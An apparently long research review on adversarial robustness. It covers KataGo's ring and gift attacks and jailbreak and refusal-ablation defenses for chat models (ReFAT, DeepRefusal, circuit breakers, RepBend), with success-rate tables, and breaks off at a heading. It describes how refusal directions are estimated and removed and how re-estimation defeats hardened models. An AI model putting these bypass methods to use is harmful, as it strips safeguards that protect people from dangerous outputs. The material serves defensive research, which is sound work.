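In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, began the first defense by starting 0.08% of the program's self-play games from handwritten ring positions. He later raised this share to a few tenths of a percent as players found new examples. By May 2023, this training had enabled KataGo to win 94.1% of games against the original adversary even without search, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*.

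Each time, though, further training of the adversary brought the attack back. The table shows results from KataGo's main training run.

| KataGo version | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before hardening | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023, 5 months of hardening | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, 1 year | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
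| December 2023, 1 year | Gift attack | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024, 1.4 years | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024, 1.4 years | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |

The rise from 47% to 75% suggests that the defense wasn't exhausting the available attacks. It doesn't prove that KataGo became more vulnerable, because the adversaries were trained differently and the network's design also changed.

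In the gift attack, which doesn't use rings, the adversary sets up the board so that KataGo needlessly gives up two stones in an attempt to capture one in return. A rule against repeating an earlier board position then blocks the recapture, and one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives an input that marks the forbidden moves. The researchers found the attack by starting from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet learned to use rings. The attack's success rate fell when KataGo searched more.

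In February 2024, Wu added positions from the gift attack and the latest ring attack to KataGo's training. By May, the fixed gift adversary's win rate had fallen from 91% to 0% (no wins in 200 games), and the fixed ring adversary's had fallen from 65% to 3%. But when the researchers resumed training an older ring adversary against the May 2024 network, it reached the 75% and 56% win rates in the last two rows of the table. Its new rings were longer and larger than the original rings.

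### Nine rounds of attack and defense

Wu's defense used very few adversarial games and changed only occasionally. For the second defense, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the defended KataGo, and repeated this until they had nine defended versions and nine adversaries. KataGo played 18% of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its general skill.

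Each version of the Go program quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the adversary it trained on, at 256 visits. The ninth version also beat all eight earlier adversaries, probably because games from every round stayed in its training data. But the versions rarely won every game, even against opponents that played badly apart from their attack.

The researchers' ninth adversary then won 59% of games against the ninth version at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536 visits, which is about a thousand times the search KataGo needs to be superhuman. In a separate test, they trained an adversary that had never played the first eight versions. It won 81% of games at 512 visits, again with a ring.

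More search did help against this outsider, which won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits. A second outsider's win rate fell from 91% at 512 visits to 5% at 4,096. But the ninth adversary remained effective at 65,536 visits, although it had trained only against opponents with up to 512. Testing only the two outsiders could therefore have wrongly suggested that enough search made the defense secure. A stalled attack is also poor evidence of safety, according to the full version of the paper (2024). The original ring adversary made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor) and then abruptly found a strategy that beat KataGo even when KataGo used much more search.

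The defender also got somewhat less useful practice than nine rounds suggests, because some of its opponents were weak. The fifth, sixth and eighth adversaries did poorly against the versions they were supposed to beat when those versions searched as few as 16 positions. The researchers suspect that these adversaries got stuck in training, since the ninth beat all the versions. A better-funded experiment might produce a stronger defense, though presumably also a stronger final attacker.

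The hardening also made the program worse at ordinary play. With both sides at 4,096 visits, the original undefended network won 66% of games against the ninth version. This is the Go counterpart of over-refusal, and it weakens the argument that making a game program robust shouldn't reduce its playing strength.

### A different architecture

KataGo's standard network is convolutional, so it builds its representation of the board from small neighborhoods, which may make a large ring hard to recognize. Wu suggested that such networks learn a local rule for whether a group is safe, and that the rule fails on larger groups. A commenter on *Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes*, a post about the attack, suspected the same and compared the attempted repairs to "squeezing a balloon".

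For the third defense, Tseng and colleagues replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, in which distant parts of the board can influence each other directly. They trained it from scratch through self-play until it played at about the level of top humans with 32,768 visits. A retrained ring adversary won 78% of games against it at 65,536 visits. The original adversary, which had not been trained against a transformer, still won 2.5% at 512 visits. Convolution is therefore not the cause of the weakness, or at least not the only one. The team now suspects self-play, because a program that plays only itself may never learn that its way of judging groups fails on rings.

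*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports more encouraging results for a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 games that the original adversary had played against KataGo, this mixed network judged the rings of stones more accurately than a purely convolutional one. It also defended better against the adversary itself. But the adversary had been trained to beat KataGo and was not retrained against the mixed network, so the paper tests only a fixed attack. Tseng and colleagues describe the mixed design as more robust but still vulnerable.

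KataGo has improved considerably since these experiments. Its training site announced strong new networks in March and April 2026, and a transformer version followed that summer. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from the game-analysis service AI Sensei, credits the new design with fewer misreadings of complicated fights. Both pages discuss strength in ordinary play, and neither reports a test against a newly trained adversary. *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an undated Go Magic interview, still includes circular groups among the positions that are difficult for Go programs. Tseng and colleagues allow that a much deeper transformer might solve the problem, so the 2026 networks could be better, but their own result is a reason not to assume that they are.

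### What each side pays

Tseng and colleagues report that retraining the ring adversary against the May 2024 network raised its win rate from 0% to as much as 92%, using 8% of the compute that went into the defense. According to the training records in the full version, KataGo's main run used about 18,400 GPU-days between the last network before hardening and the May 2024 one. Retraining the adversary took about 1,450 GPU-days on top of those used for the original attack. But under 1% of KataGo's games in that period started from adversarial positions, and the rest were ordinary practice. The 8% therefore compares the compute used for an attack with the compute used to make KataGo better at Go in general.

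The nine-round experiment separates the two costs more cleanly:

| | GPU-days |
|---|---|
| Training the nine defended versions | 282 |
| Training the nine adversaries | 5,114 |
| Final defense alone | 85 |
| Final attack alone | 1,005 |

By this measure, attacking took 18 times as much compute as defending. The paper reports 26% for the ninth adversary because it divides by all the compute used to produce the ninth version, including KataGo's original training and all the earlier adversaries.

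Both ways of counting are reasonable, but they measure different things. Training a program to resist a known attack takes little compute. To stay ahead, a defender must also discover attacks before anyone else does, which takes more. An attacker can also build on earlier work. The adversary that beat the May 2024 network started from one made a year earlier, and the final stage of its training took only 293 GPU-days.

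Refusal is probably harder to defend than Go play, because estimating a refusal direction takes a tiny fraction of the effort the Go adversaries needed. They had to learn a whole strategy by playing games against an opponent whose weights they couldn't see.

### A new weakness or an old one

The gift attack is a case of displacement because it exploits a weakness unrelated to rings. Wu found that older KataGo networks also misjudged the gift positions, so the hardening doesn't seem to have created this weakness. The researchers had not found it while an easier attack was available.

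Every adversary from the nine rounds used a ring, as did both outsiders and the adversary that beat the transformer, but the details varied. The second adversary put a very large group inside the ring, later ones used small groups or groups with repeated captures, and the ninth used a compact diamond. To a human player these are all the same trick, and anyone who can beat one can almost certainly beat the rest.

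The later attacks mostly exploited an old weakness that training had fixed only in some cases. If training had instead moved the weakness from one kind of ring to another, these attacks should fail against earlier versions of KataGo, which had not yet gone through that training. But the adversaries generally beat all the earlier versions as well as the one they trained on, and the ninth adversary beats every version even at high search. At 65,536 visits, the 2024 ring adversary also won 35% of games against the December 2023 network, while the adversary made for that network won 27%. Training moved the weakness only if each kind of ring counts as a separate weakness, which may be close to how KataGo processes them but isn't how a person would describe the problem.

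Tseng and colleagues conclude that these programs fail to represent ring shapes as a feature, even after training on many examples where the shape decides the game. If they are right, KataGo learned a collection of special cases instead of the general concept. Chat models have an advantage here because they already have a general refusal signal that hardening can build on, but that signal also gives attackers a single target, which the Go adversaries never had.

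The comparison with older versions could be useful for language models too. After hardening a model, researchers can take each attack that still works and try it on the original. If it also works there, the hardening left an existing weakness open. If it works only on the hardened model, the hardening probably introduced the weakness or moved it. For ablation, a fair comparison requires estimating the direction separately on each model.

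## Author tests of training a model to refuse without its refusal direction

Several teams have trained chat models to keep refusing when their refusal direction is missing. Each team provided the first evidence for its own defense.

### Evidence for a shared feature

Yu and colleagues argued that unrelated jailbreaks all weaken the refusal direction, based on tests of four attacks. GCG uses the model's gradients to find a suffix to add to the request, and PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request until the target complies. AutoDAN evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm, and HumanJailbreaks is a fixed set of templates that people wrote. They applied all four attacks to 400 harmful requests on Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B.

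For each attack, they took the requests on which it succeeded and computed the average shift at every layer:

s = (average activation on the attacked requests) − (average activation on the same requests without the attack)

They then compared s with −r, which points from harmful requests toward harmless ones. The similarity was well above chance except in the earliest layers, but it was only partial, with the cosine staying below 0.6 on Llama and Mistral. The squared cosine is the share of a shift's squared length that lies along a given direction, so at a cosine of 0.5, only a quarter of the shift's squared length lies along the refusal direction. The rest could be a side effect of the changed wording or include something else that helps the attack.

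To find out, the researchers put back the refusal component and left everything else as the attack had made it:

x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂ + m r̂

Here m is the average component along r̂ on the original harmful requests. All four attacks lost most of their success on all three models, which suggests that the other changes were not enough to produce a harmful answer.

Another possible reading is that a strong refusal signal blocks harmful answers however the attack worked, just as Arditi and colleagues made models refuse harmless requests by adding the direction. Yu and colleagues therefore checked the models' general abilities with the component held at its harmful level. Llama's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell only from 7.24 to 7.07, and none of the three models lost as much as a point on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. A model that refused everything would surely do worse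 in conversation, so the check makes this reading less likely. But the scores are hard to reconcile with Arditi and colleagues' result, and Yu and colleagues don't discuss the difference.

The restoration test is good evidence that these attacks need a weak refusal signal to succeed on an ordinary model. A model that no longer depends on that signal might still be vulnerable in some other way, so the researchers had to train one and attack it.

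### Refusal feature adversarial training

The method, called ReFAT, uses 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals and 5,000 harmless conversations. It adds 150 harmless requests that merely sound risky, from a test set called XSTest. Training repeats the following steps:

1. Every four training steps, run the current model on 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests and recompute the refusal direction at each layer as a difference in means.
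2. With probability p, remove this direction from the model's activations on harmful requests.
3. Train the model to refuse the harmful requests, whether or not the direction is there.
4. Train it to answer the harmless requests helpfully, with its activations always intact.

As a formula, the training minimizes

p × (loss on refusals without the direction) + (1 − p) × (loss on refusals with it) + (loss on helpful answers)

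The researchers chose p = 0.5 because the model also has to refuse when nobody is interfering with it. The last term keeps the model from lowering its loss by refusing everything. Recomputing the direction matters because training changes the activations, so an old estimate may stop capturing refusal.

The method needs only 50% more forward passes (runs of the model on an input) than ordinary fine-tuning. R2D2, an older defense that searches for adversarial suffixes during training, needs more than 2,500 times as many as ordinary fine-tuning.

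For the final test, the researchers used 400 requests and averaged the verdicts of three judge models. In the table, the middle row for each model shows the results of ordinary refusal training on the same data, without removing the refusal direction. The last column gives the share of harmless but risky-sounding requests that the model answered, so higher is better there.

| Model and training | No attack | Ablation | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Human templates | Harmless requests answered |
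|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 10.4% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 29.9% | 2.1% | 7.1% | 97.2% |
| Refusal training | 4.9% | 50.8% | 28.3% | 29.1% | 1.5% | 7.2% | 96.4% |
| ReFAT | 7.6% | 10.4% | 13.3% | 11.5% | 0.9% | 5.5% | 97.6% |
| Mistral-7B, original | 41.1% | 85.6% | 63.5% | 69.7% | 77.4% | 72.9% | 92.4% |
| Refusal training | 13.5% | 70.0% | 57.5% | 43.4% | 50.1% | 15.3% | 88.4% |
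| ReFAT | 5.8% | 21.1% | 16.6% | 21.8% | 28.5% | 6.5% | 88.4% |
| Gemma-7B, original | 28.7% | 92.8% | 61.4% | 38.4% | 13.0% | 26.2% | 89.2% |
| Refusal training | 5.1% | 44.2% | 54.7% | 29.5% | 11.8% | 9.9% | 88.4% |
| ReFAT | 5.2% | 18.8% | 11.6% | 8.8% | 6.5% | 9.9% | 88.7% |

The success rate of ablation attacks fell from 53.3% to 10.4% on Llama, from 85.6% to 21.1% on Mistral and from 92.8% to 18.8% on Gemma. Some of this drop came from training the models on more refusals. On Gemma, ordinary refusal training alone cut the rate to 44.2%, and it accounts for the entire fall in the success of template attacks. Removing the direction during training lowered ablation success by about a further 25 points on Gemma, 40 on Llama and 49 on Mistral.

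The results for prompt attacks are more relevant to the shared-feature hypothesis, because the training data contained no jailbreak prompts. Compared with ordinary refusal training, ReFAT cut GCG's success rate from 57.5% to 16.6% on Mistral and from 54.7% to 11.6% on Gemma. Closure predicts this kind of transfer. But GCG's success rate on Llama fell by only about half, and AutoDAN still worked on 28.5% of requests on Mistral.

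GCG and PAIR search for prompts against whichever model they attack, so they adapt to some extent. But the researchers ran them with default settings and didn't design any attack around what ReFAT does. Their test can show that the protection extends to familiar attacks that the model didn't train on, but it doesn't measure how much an attacker who had read the paper could achieve.

The ablation figures deserve more caution. The paper doesn't state whether the direction removed in the test came from the original model or the hardened one. If it came from the original, the test measured only an attack that wasn't adapted to the hardened model. The attack also looks weak, since it succeeded on 53.3% of requests on the undefended Llama-3-8B, where Muhamed and colleagues reached 85%. Different requests and judges may explain some of the gap, but a better version of ablation might also succeed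 more often on the hardened model.

Over-refusal seems low, but the 100 XSTest requests used to test it come from the same set as the 150 in the training data. On a second test of 5,700 exam questions, the hardened Llama refused none, Mistral two and Gemma six. Few exam questions sound dangerous, so the second test rules out only severe over-refusal.

With the refusal direction ablated, the original Llama tended to open with a friendly or playful line and then provide the harmful answer. The hardened Llama opened in much the same tone, but then refused or explained why the request was harmful. This suggests that ablation still disrupted the usual first words of a refusal, but that the hardened model no longer depended on them to refuse.

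Some GCG prompts got the hardened Llama to respond in another language or very colloquial English, which points to a remaining gap. Yu and colleagues recommend closing it by estimating the refusal direction from more varied instructions. They give examples of these prompts but no count, so it isn't clear how much of the attack's remaining success they explain. If the pattern is common, it is displacement, and an attacker who searched for such prompts deliberately should do better than one who found them by chance.

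### Latent adversarial training

ReFAT assumes that defenders already know which direction attackers will target. Latent adversarial training searches for a harmful change to the activations instead. Casper and colleagues split the model into early layers f, which turn an input into activations, and later layers g, which turn those into an output. The objective is

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(x) + δ), y) ]

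This is Mądry and colleagues' formula with the attack δ applied to the activations instead of the input. The limit ε keeps the attack small, because a large enough change could make any model fail.

Casper and colleagues aimed to protect models against unanticipated inputs, so their threat model excludes people who can edit activations. On an image classifier, they tested 18 kinds of attack that the training had left out. They summarized the trade-off between ordinary accuracy and robustness as the area under a curve, which improved 68% more than with ordinary adversarial training. On a text classifier, the advantage was only about 1%.

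In tests on Llama-2-7B, the method did better than adversarial training at removing trojans on one dataset and worse on another, and some settings entrenched the trojans further. The tests didn't include jailbreaks.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, adapted the method to jailbreaks by giving the attacker a specific goal. For each harmful request x, they prepared a refusal y and a harmful answer ỹ. The attacker looks for the perturbation that makes the harmful answer most likely:

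δ* = the δ, within the size limit, that minimizes L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ)

The model then trains to produce y with δ* in place. In the jailbreak experiments, the attacker could perturb the residual stream at four layers, but only at the tokens of the request. The researchers combined this with a similar attack on the input embeddings and with training on harmless conversations. These are their results for Llama-3-8B, averaged over three training runs:

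| Attack | Original | Refusal training | With latent adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Attacker writes the start of the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt (optimized tokens) | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples of compliance, plus GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% |

The model still answered 99.8% of ordinary harmless requests, but its MMLU score fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. The Llama-3 comparison didn't include a model trained on embedding attacks alone, so it can't separate the contribution of those attacks from that of the deeper perturbations. The researchers also found jailbreaks by hand, including one that presented a harmful request as a question about history.

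They didn't test ablation, but other teams did when using the released model as a baseline. Yu and colleagues found that ablation succeeded on 45.0% of requests, compared with 53.3% on the original Llama-3-8B. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, measured 91.0%, compared with 92.5%. The defense provided little protection in either test. Success rates were much higher in the second, presumably because the teams used different requests, judges and versions of the attack.

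This may be because the deliberately chosen changes to the residual stream used in training were small and applied at only four layers and only to the request. Ablation has no size limit and can act at every layer while the model writes its answer. The training may also make refusal easier to isolate, since *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* reports that refusal becomes more concentrated.

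Sheshadri and colleagues also tested whether retraining could restore hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge that they had tried to make a model forget. Brief retraining on two examples, which an attacker with the weights could do, restored an average of 74.7% of the lost performance. Adding latent adversarial training to the forgetting process reduced this to 59.9%.

### DeepRefusal

DeepRefusal, a defense by Xie and colleagues, also removes the refusal direction itself, but differs from ReFAT in when and where it does so. It estimates one direction before training and keeps it fixed. During training, it selects each layer with probability p, then each token within a selected layer with the same probability, and removes the direction at the selected tokens. With p = 0.5, this affects about a quarter of the positions, in a different pattern each time. This is meant to make the model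 rebuild its refusal from many partly damaged states.

The training also simulates an attacker who writes the beginning of the model's answer. Some examples supply the first 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, and the model has to break off and refuse. The entire training took about 45 minutes on a single graphics processor.

Xie and colleagues tested ablation in two ways, once with the original model's direction and once with a direction computed on the model under attack. With the newly computed direction, the attack's success rate fell from 92.5% to 0.2% on Llama-3-8B, from 78.9% to 0% on Gemma-7B, and from 90.4% to 36.9% on Llama-2-7B. Ablation with the original direction never succeeded on the defended Llama-2-7B, so a test that used only that direction would have missed the remaining vulnerability.

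The researchers also varied p on Llama-3-8B, and here the two tests diverge even more:

| Removal probability p | Old direction | Re-estimated direction | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.6% | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 56.6% | 79.7% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 11.1% | 73.5% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 3.3% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.2% | 0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0% | 49.5% |

At p = 0.3, a developer who tested only the old direction would see the attack's success rate fall from 76.6% to 11.1% and might release the model. An attacker who spent a few minutes estimating a new direction would succeed almost as often as if training had never removed the direction. This is relocation in a real model, and it closely resembles the two-coordinate example.

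The fixed test, which uses the old direction, was enough to reject the version at p = 0.1, where the attack still succeeded on 56.6% of requests. On that test, the versions at p = 0.3 (11.1%) and p = 0.5 (0.4%) would both look like successful defenses, and only the re-estimated attack separates them. Re-estimation by the designers is a clear improvement, but they can test only the methods they think to try, so later tests by other attackers carry more weight.

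Xie and colleagues tried several other ways to construct a refusal direction. One used the boundary that best separates harmful from harmless activations, and two used directions from the refusal cones that Wollschläger and colleagues found. None succeeded on more than 1.3% of requests on the hardened Llama-3-8B. They didn't test these on Llama-2-7B, where the standard estimate had already shown a weakness.

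Their comparison with ReFAT is harder to interpret. When they recomputed the direction during training, as Yu and colleagues had, re-estimated ablation succeeded on 75.8% of requests, compared with 0.2% for the fixed direction. They attribute this to unstable estimates that didn't reliably control refusal. But this version also failed on 76.2% of requests when the attacker wrote the start of the answer, while a model trained on such openings without any ablation failed on 3.0%. Something besides the choice of direction seems to have gone wrong in that training run, so the result is weak evidence about ReFAT as Yu and colleagues built it.

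Against prompt-based attacks, the gains depended on the model. The success rate of CodeAttack, which disguises requests as programming tasks, fell from 87.1% to 0.2% on Llama-3-8B. On Mistral-7B it fell only from 86.5% to 73.5%, and ordinary refusal training had already lowered it to 77.5%. The paper's headline reduction of about 95% therefore doesn't apply to every model and attack.

DeepRefusal did better than ReFAT on requests in other languages. Xie and colleagues tested it on 440 harmful requests from an existing benchmark, SORRY-Bench, translated into Chinese, French, Tamil, Marathi and Malayalam. On Llama-3-8B, the attack success rate fell from between 20% and 29% to below 1% in every language, and on Mistral-7B it fell to between 3% and 6%. These results are encouraging given ReFAT's failures, but the requests were plain translations, while the prompts that beat ReFAT also carried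 suffixes optimized to produce a harmful answer.

The table also shows that stronger removal, raising p from 0.5 to 1, barely improved security but increased refusals of risky-sounding harmless requests from 28.5% to 49.5%. Even at 0.5, Llama-3-8B's MT-Bench score fell from 6.89 to 5.94, the largest drop among the defenses compared. The researchers don't report over-refusal rates for the original models, so the full increase is unknown. The hardened Mistral-7B refused only 8.5% of harmless requests, compared with 33.0% after ordinary refusal training.

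Xie and colleagues call access to the model's internal states "an unrealistically strong attack setting". That is reasonable for a model behind a company's interface, but attackers normally have this access to an open-weight model.

### Longer refusals

In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) change what a refusal looks like, without removing the refusal direction during training. They suspect that models refuse in such short and repetitive phrases that the refusal signal becomes concentrated and easy to find.

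The researchers used GPT-4o to write refusals for 4,289 harmful requests. Each refusal gives a neutral overview of the topic, explicitly declines the request, and then explains the ethical reasons. They fine-tuned three small models on these refusals and 5,711 ordinary instructions with helpful answers. They reasoned that a refusal with more varied content should draw on more of the model's activity, so that removing one direction would leave enough for the model to still refuse.

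The attack recomputed candidate directions at every layer and several token positions of each fine-tuned model, then kept the one that reduced refusal most while leaving at least 70% of replies coherent. This adapts the attack to the defense, although it still makes only one edit. The refusal rates come from 550 harmful questions. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

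| Model | Refusal after ablation, original | Refusal after ablation, defended | Defended model's MMLU, before → after ablation | Defended model's perplexity, before → after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 20.7% | 92.7% | 46.4 → 41.8 | 16.7 → 20.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.1% | 90.9% | 65.0 → 64.5 | 23.7 → 25.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.6% | 96.7% | 59.6 → 54.4 | 26.7 → 49.5 |

The defended models kept refusing under attack, and the attack noticeably damaged two of them. Directions that reduced refusal more also tended to reduce general ability. This helps protect an open-weight model, because an attacker who partly succeeds is left with a less capable model. But the damage to Qwen2.5-3B was slight, so an attacker would have little reason not to try again on that model.

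Abu Shairah and colleagues compared their models with the original chat models, but not with versions trained on short refusals to the same requests. Some of the protection could therefore come from the extra refusal training. That training probably doesn't account for all of it, since in Xie and colleagues' tests ordinary refusal training lowered the success rate of re-estimated ablation on Llama-2-7B only from 90.4% to 73.3%.

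The tests also lack a control for over-refusal. The judge classified replies as safe or unsafe, so a model could score well even if it refused harmless requests too or stopped after its neutral overview. MMLU and perplexity wouldn't reveal either behavior.

The measurements also only partly support the proposed explanation. The researchers measured the distance between the average activations on harmful and harmless requests. Ablation shrank this distance less in the defended models, which they take as the reason those models can still tell the two kinds of request apart. But on Llama-2-7B, the distance after ablation was 83.3 in the original model, which mostly complied, and only 61.0 in the defended one, which mostly refused. So distance alone can't explain why the defended model refuses more. It may use a smaller difference more effectively, or rely on something that a comparison of averages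 misses.

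## Author tests of circuit breakers and related training

A model that refuses more reliably can still write a harmful answer if an attack gets past the refusal. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, tried to remove that ability. Their method leaves refusal in place and changes the activations that produce harmful text, so that the text becomes incoherent as the model writes it.

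### How circuit breakers work

Training uses two sets of text. The circuit breaker set contains harmful requests with harmful answers, which an uncensored model wrote. The retain set contains ordinary conversations, plus requests from XSTest that sound risky but are harmless.

When a model already refuses well, a harmful request puts it into a refusing state, so its activations differ from those that would produce a harmful answer. To avoid this, Zou and colleagues deleted the request and kept only the answer. For Llama-3, they also added refusals to the retain set. Without these refusals, the model resisted attacks somewhat better but lost general ability.

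At each step, the same text goes through a frozen copy of the original model and through the copy in training. Let h be the original's activation at some layer and token, and h′ the activation of the new copy at the same place. There are two losses:

rerouting loss = max(0, cos(h, h′)), on the circuit breaker set

retain loss = ‖h − h′‖, on the retain set

Suppose a harmful answer gives h = (3, 4), which has length 5. Before training, h′ is the same vector, so the cosine is 1 and the rerouting loss is at its highest. If training moves h′ to (5, 0), the cosine falls to (3 × 5 + 4 × 0) / (5 × 5) = 0.6. At (4, −3), it is (12 − 12) / 25 = 0, and the loss is zero. At (−3, −4), the cosine is −1, but the loss is still zero because it uses the maximum of the cosine and zero, so turning h′ past a right angle doesn't lower the loss further.

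The retain loss instead measures how far a harmless activation has moved. If the activation drifts from (1, 2) to (1, 2.5), the loss is 0.5, and it falls to zero only if the activation returns exactly to (1, 2).

The rerouting loss doesn't specify a destination. The vectors (4, −3) and (−4, 3) satisfy it equally well, and so does (8, −6), because length doesn't affect a cosine. Zou and colleagues saw the activations grow much longer when the circuit breaker triggered, although nothing in the training required it. They also tried pushing harmful activations toward random vectors. Some versions failed to train, and the one that worked was less robust.

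The total loss at step t of T is

α(1 − t/2T) × (rerouting loss) + α(t/2T) × (retain loss)

With α = 10, the value for Llama-3-8B, the two weights start at about 10 and 0, reach 7.5 and 2.5 halfway through, and end at 5 and 5. Training therefore breaks the harmful representations first and gradually puts more weight on repairing the harmless ones. The run takes 150 steps, or about 20 minutes on one graphics processor.

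The losses apply at layers 10 and 20, and training changes only the layers up to 20. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers, so the later ones receive activations they were never trained to turn into harmful text, which is presumably why the output degenerates. In one example, Zou and colleagues supplied the opening of a harmful answer and compared the two models layer by layer. The activations diverged sharply from layer 10 onward while the model was still processing the supplied opening. With another prompt, the circuit breaker triggered only after the model had begun generating text.

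### Why it might stop unseen attacks

Zou and colleagues call the method "attack-agnostic". Attacks can take endless forms, but a successful one has to make the model produce harmful output, and the model needs some internal representation to do that. A defender who disrupts the representation doesn't have to anticipate the prompt. The model also writes one token at a time, so the attack has to keep working throughout the answer, and the defense can interrupt it at any token.

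This is a better argument for closure than the one for hardening refusal, which relied on the observation that several known attacks happen to lower the same signal. Here, the shared element is part of what it means for an attack to succeed. But the argument also assumes that harmful output always has the representation that training disrupted. The same dangerous information can appear in another language or an unusual format, which the model may represent differently.

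The original paper contains some evidence that coverage is incomplete. Zou and colleagues split the circuit breaker set into six categories of harm and trained a model on each. Protection was strong within the category a model was trained on, but in other categories it depended on how similar they were to that one. Training on a narrow category such as cybercrime carried over less well than training on a broad one such as illegal activities.

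Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, measured the same limitation for changes of form. They took 159 harmful requests with their answers, translated them into five languages and randomly changed their capitalization. For each request, they found the variant whose activations the defense moved least and divided that shift by the shift for the plain English version. A ratio of 1 would mean the defense moved every variant at least as far as the original. For circuit breakers on Llama-3-8B, the average ratio was 0.63 by straight-line distance and 0.49 by angle. The defense carries over to new forms, but at about half strength in the worst case. That may still be enough to disrupt the harmful answer, and translated requests rarely succeeded in the original tests.

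### The original results

Zou and colleagues ran their tests on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests and attacks, and checked the judge model's verdicts by hand. R2D2 in the table is the older defense that trains against GCG suffixes. The representation attack adds or subtracts a direction related to refusal, much as Arditi and colleagues did.

| Attack | Mistral-7B, original | R2D2 | Mistral-7B, circuit breakers | Llama-3-8B, original | Llama-3-8B, circuit breakers |
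|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 16.5% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Translation | 34.1% | 4.7% | 7.3% | 19.3% | 3.5% |
| Attacker writes the start of the answer | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Optimized input embeddings | 92.1% | 46.3% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Representation attack | 73.7% | 30.7% | 6.2% | 91.2% | 8.7% |
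| Average of all ten tests | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |

The comparison with R2D2 supports the rationale. R2D2 was trained on GCG and did slightly better than circuit breakers against that attack, but PAIR still succeeded against it on 59.9% of requests. Circuit-breaker training used none of these attacks, yet it weakened all of them, as closure predicts. It also barely changed general ability. On Llama-3-8B, the MT-Bench conversation score fell from 8.05 to 8.00, and the average over six other benchmarks fell from 68.8 to 68.3.

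The method also worked outside text chat. On a model that reads images, an attack that altered the picture's pixels succeeded on 91.0% of 133 harmful requests before the defense and on 14.3% after it. On 100 requests for harmful actions through software tools, such as sending fraudulent emails, compliance fell from 58% to 8%, and from 82% to 14% when the attacker forced the model to begin with a tool call. The defense did not make the model worse at ordinary tool use.

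It is less certain how hard the researchers tried to break the defense. The embedding attack, like GCG and PAIR, adapts to the defended model to some extent, and the description of the representation attack suggests that they estimated a new direction on each model. But they chose the training settings by testing against fixed attacks, and they designed none of the attacks around how circuit breakers work. When the attack supplied the start of the answer, for instance, they used a generic opening, although they note that a specific one can work better. They describe the embedding attack as a stand-in for the worst case, but Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, soon raised its success rate to 100% with a few simple changes.

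The paper limits its claims to single-turn conversations and to content that a model should never produce. Within those limits, the method became a standard point of comparison. In September 2026, Muhamed and colleagues still listed circuit breakers and the two successors described next among the main trained defenses against refusal ablation.

### Representation bending

Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, replaced the angle with a distance. Their method, RepBend, minimizes

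½‖vₛ‖ − α‖vᵤ‖ − β × (similarity among unsafe activations) + γ × (change in predictions on safe text)

Here vₛ is the difference between the new and the original activations on safe text, which includes refusals, and vᵤ is the same difference on unsafe text. The first two terms keep safe activations close to their original values and push unsafe ones away from theirs. The third pulls the activations on unsafe prompts toward each other, which is meant to produce a consistent refusal instead of random output. The last penalizes any difference between the two models' next-token predictions on safe text.

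In the earlier example, the circuit-breaker loss is zero at both (4, −3) and (8, −6). Their distances from (3, 4) are about 7.1 and 11.2, so RepBend's distance term is lower at the second, and would be lower still at a vector twice as long. Simko and colleagues point out that this term has no lower bound, so the developer has to decide when to stop training and balance the loss weights carefully. Yousefpour and colleagues acknowledge that the method is sometimes sensitive to these settings.

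RepBend lowered the average attack success rate from 60.6% to 3.2% on Mistral-7B and from 34.0% to 3.1% on Llama-3-8B across eight sets of attacks, seven of which differed from anything in the training data. The public circuit-breaker models averaged 11.7% and 8.0% on the same tests. RepBend was trained on a large collection of jailbreak prompts, which could have given it an advantage, but circuit breakers retrained on the same sources did no better than the public versions (19.2% and 8.6%).

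Attackers who can retrain the model remain a problem. Yousefpour and colleagues found that a model trained with RepBend relearns harmful content after fine-tuning on unsafe data. They also occasionally saw gibberish in the model's output.

### Triplet training

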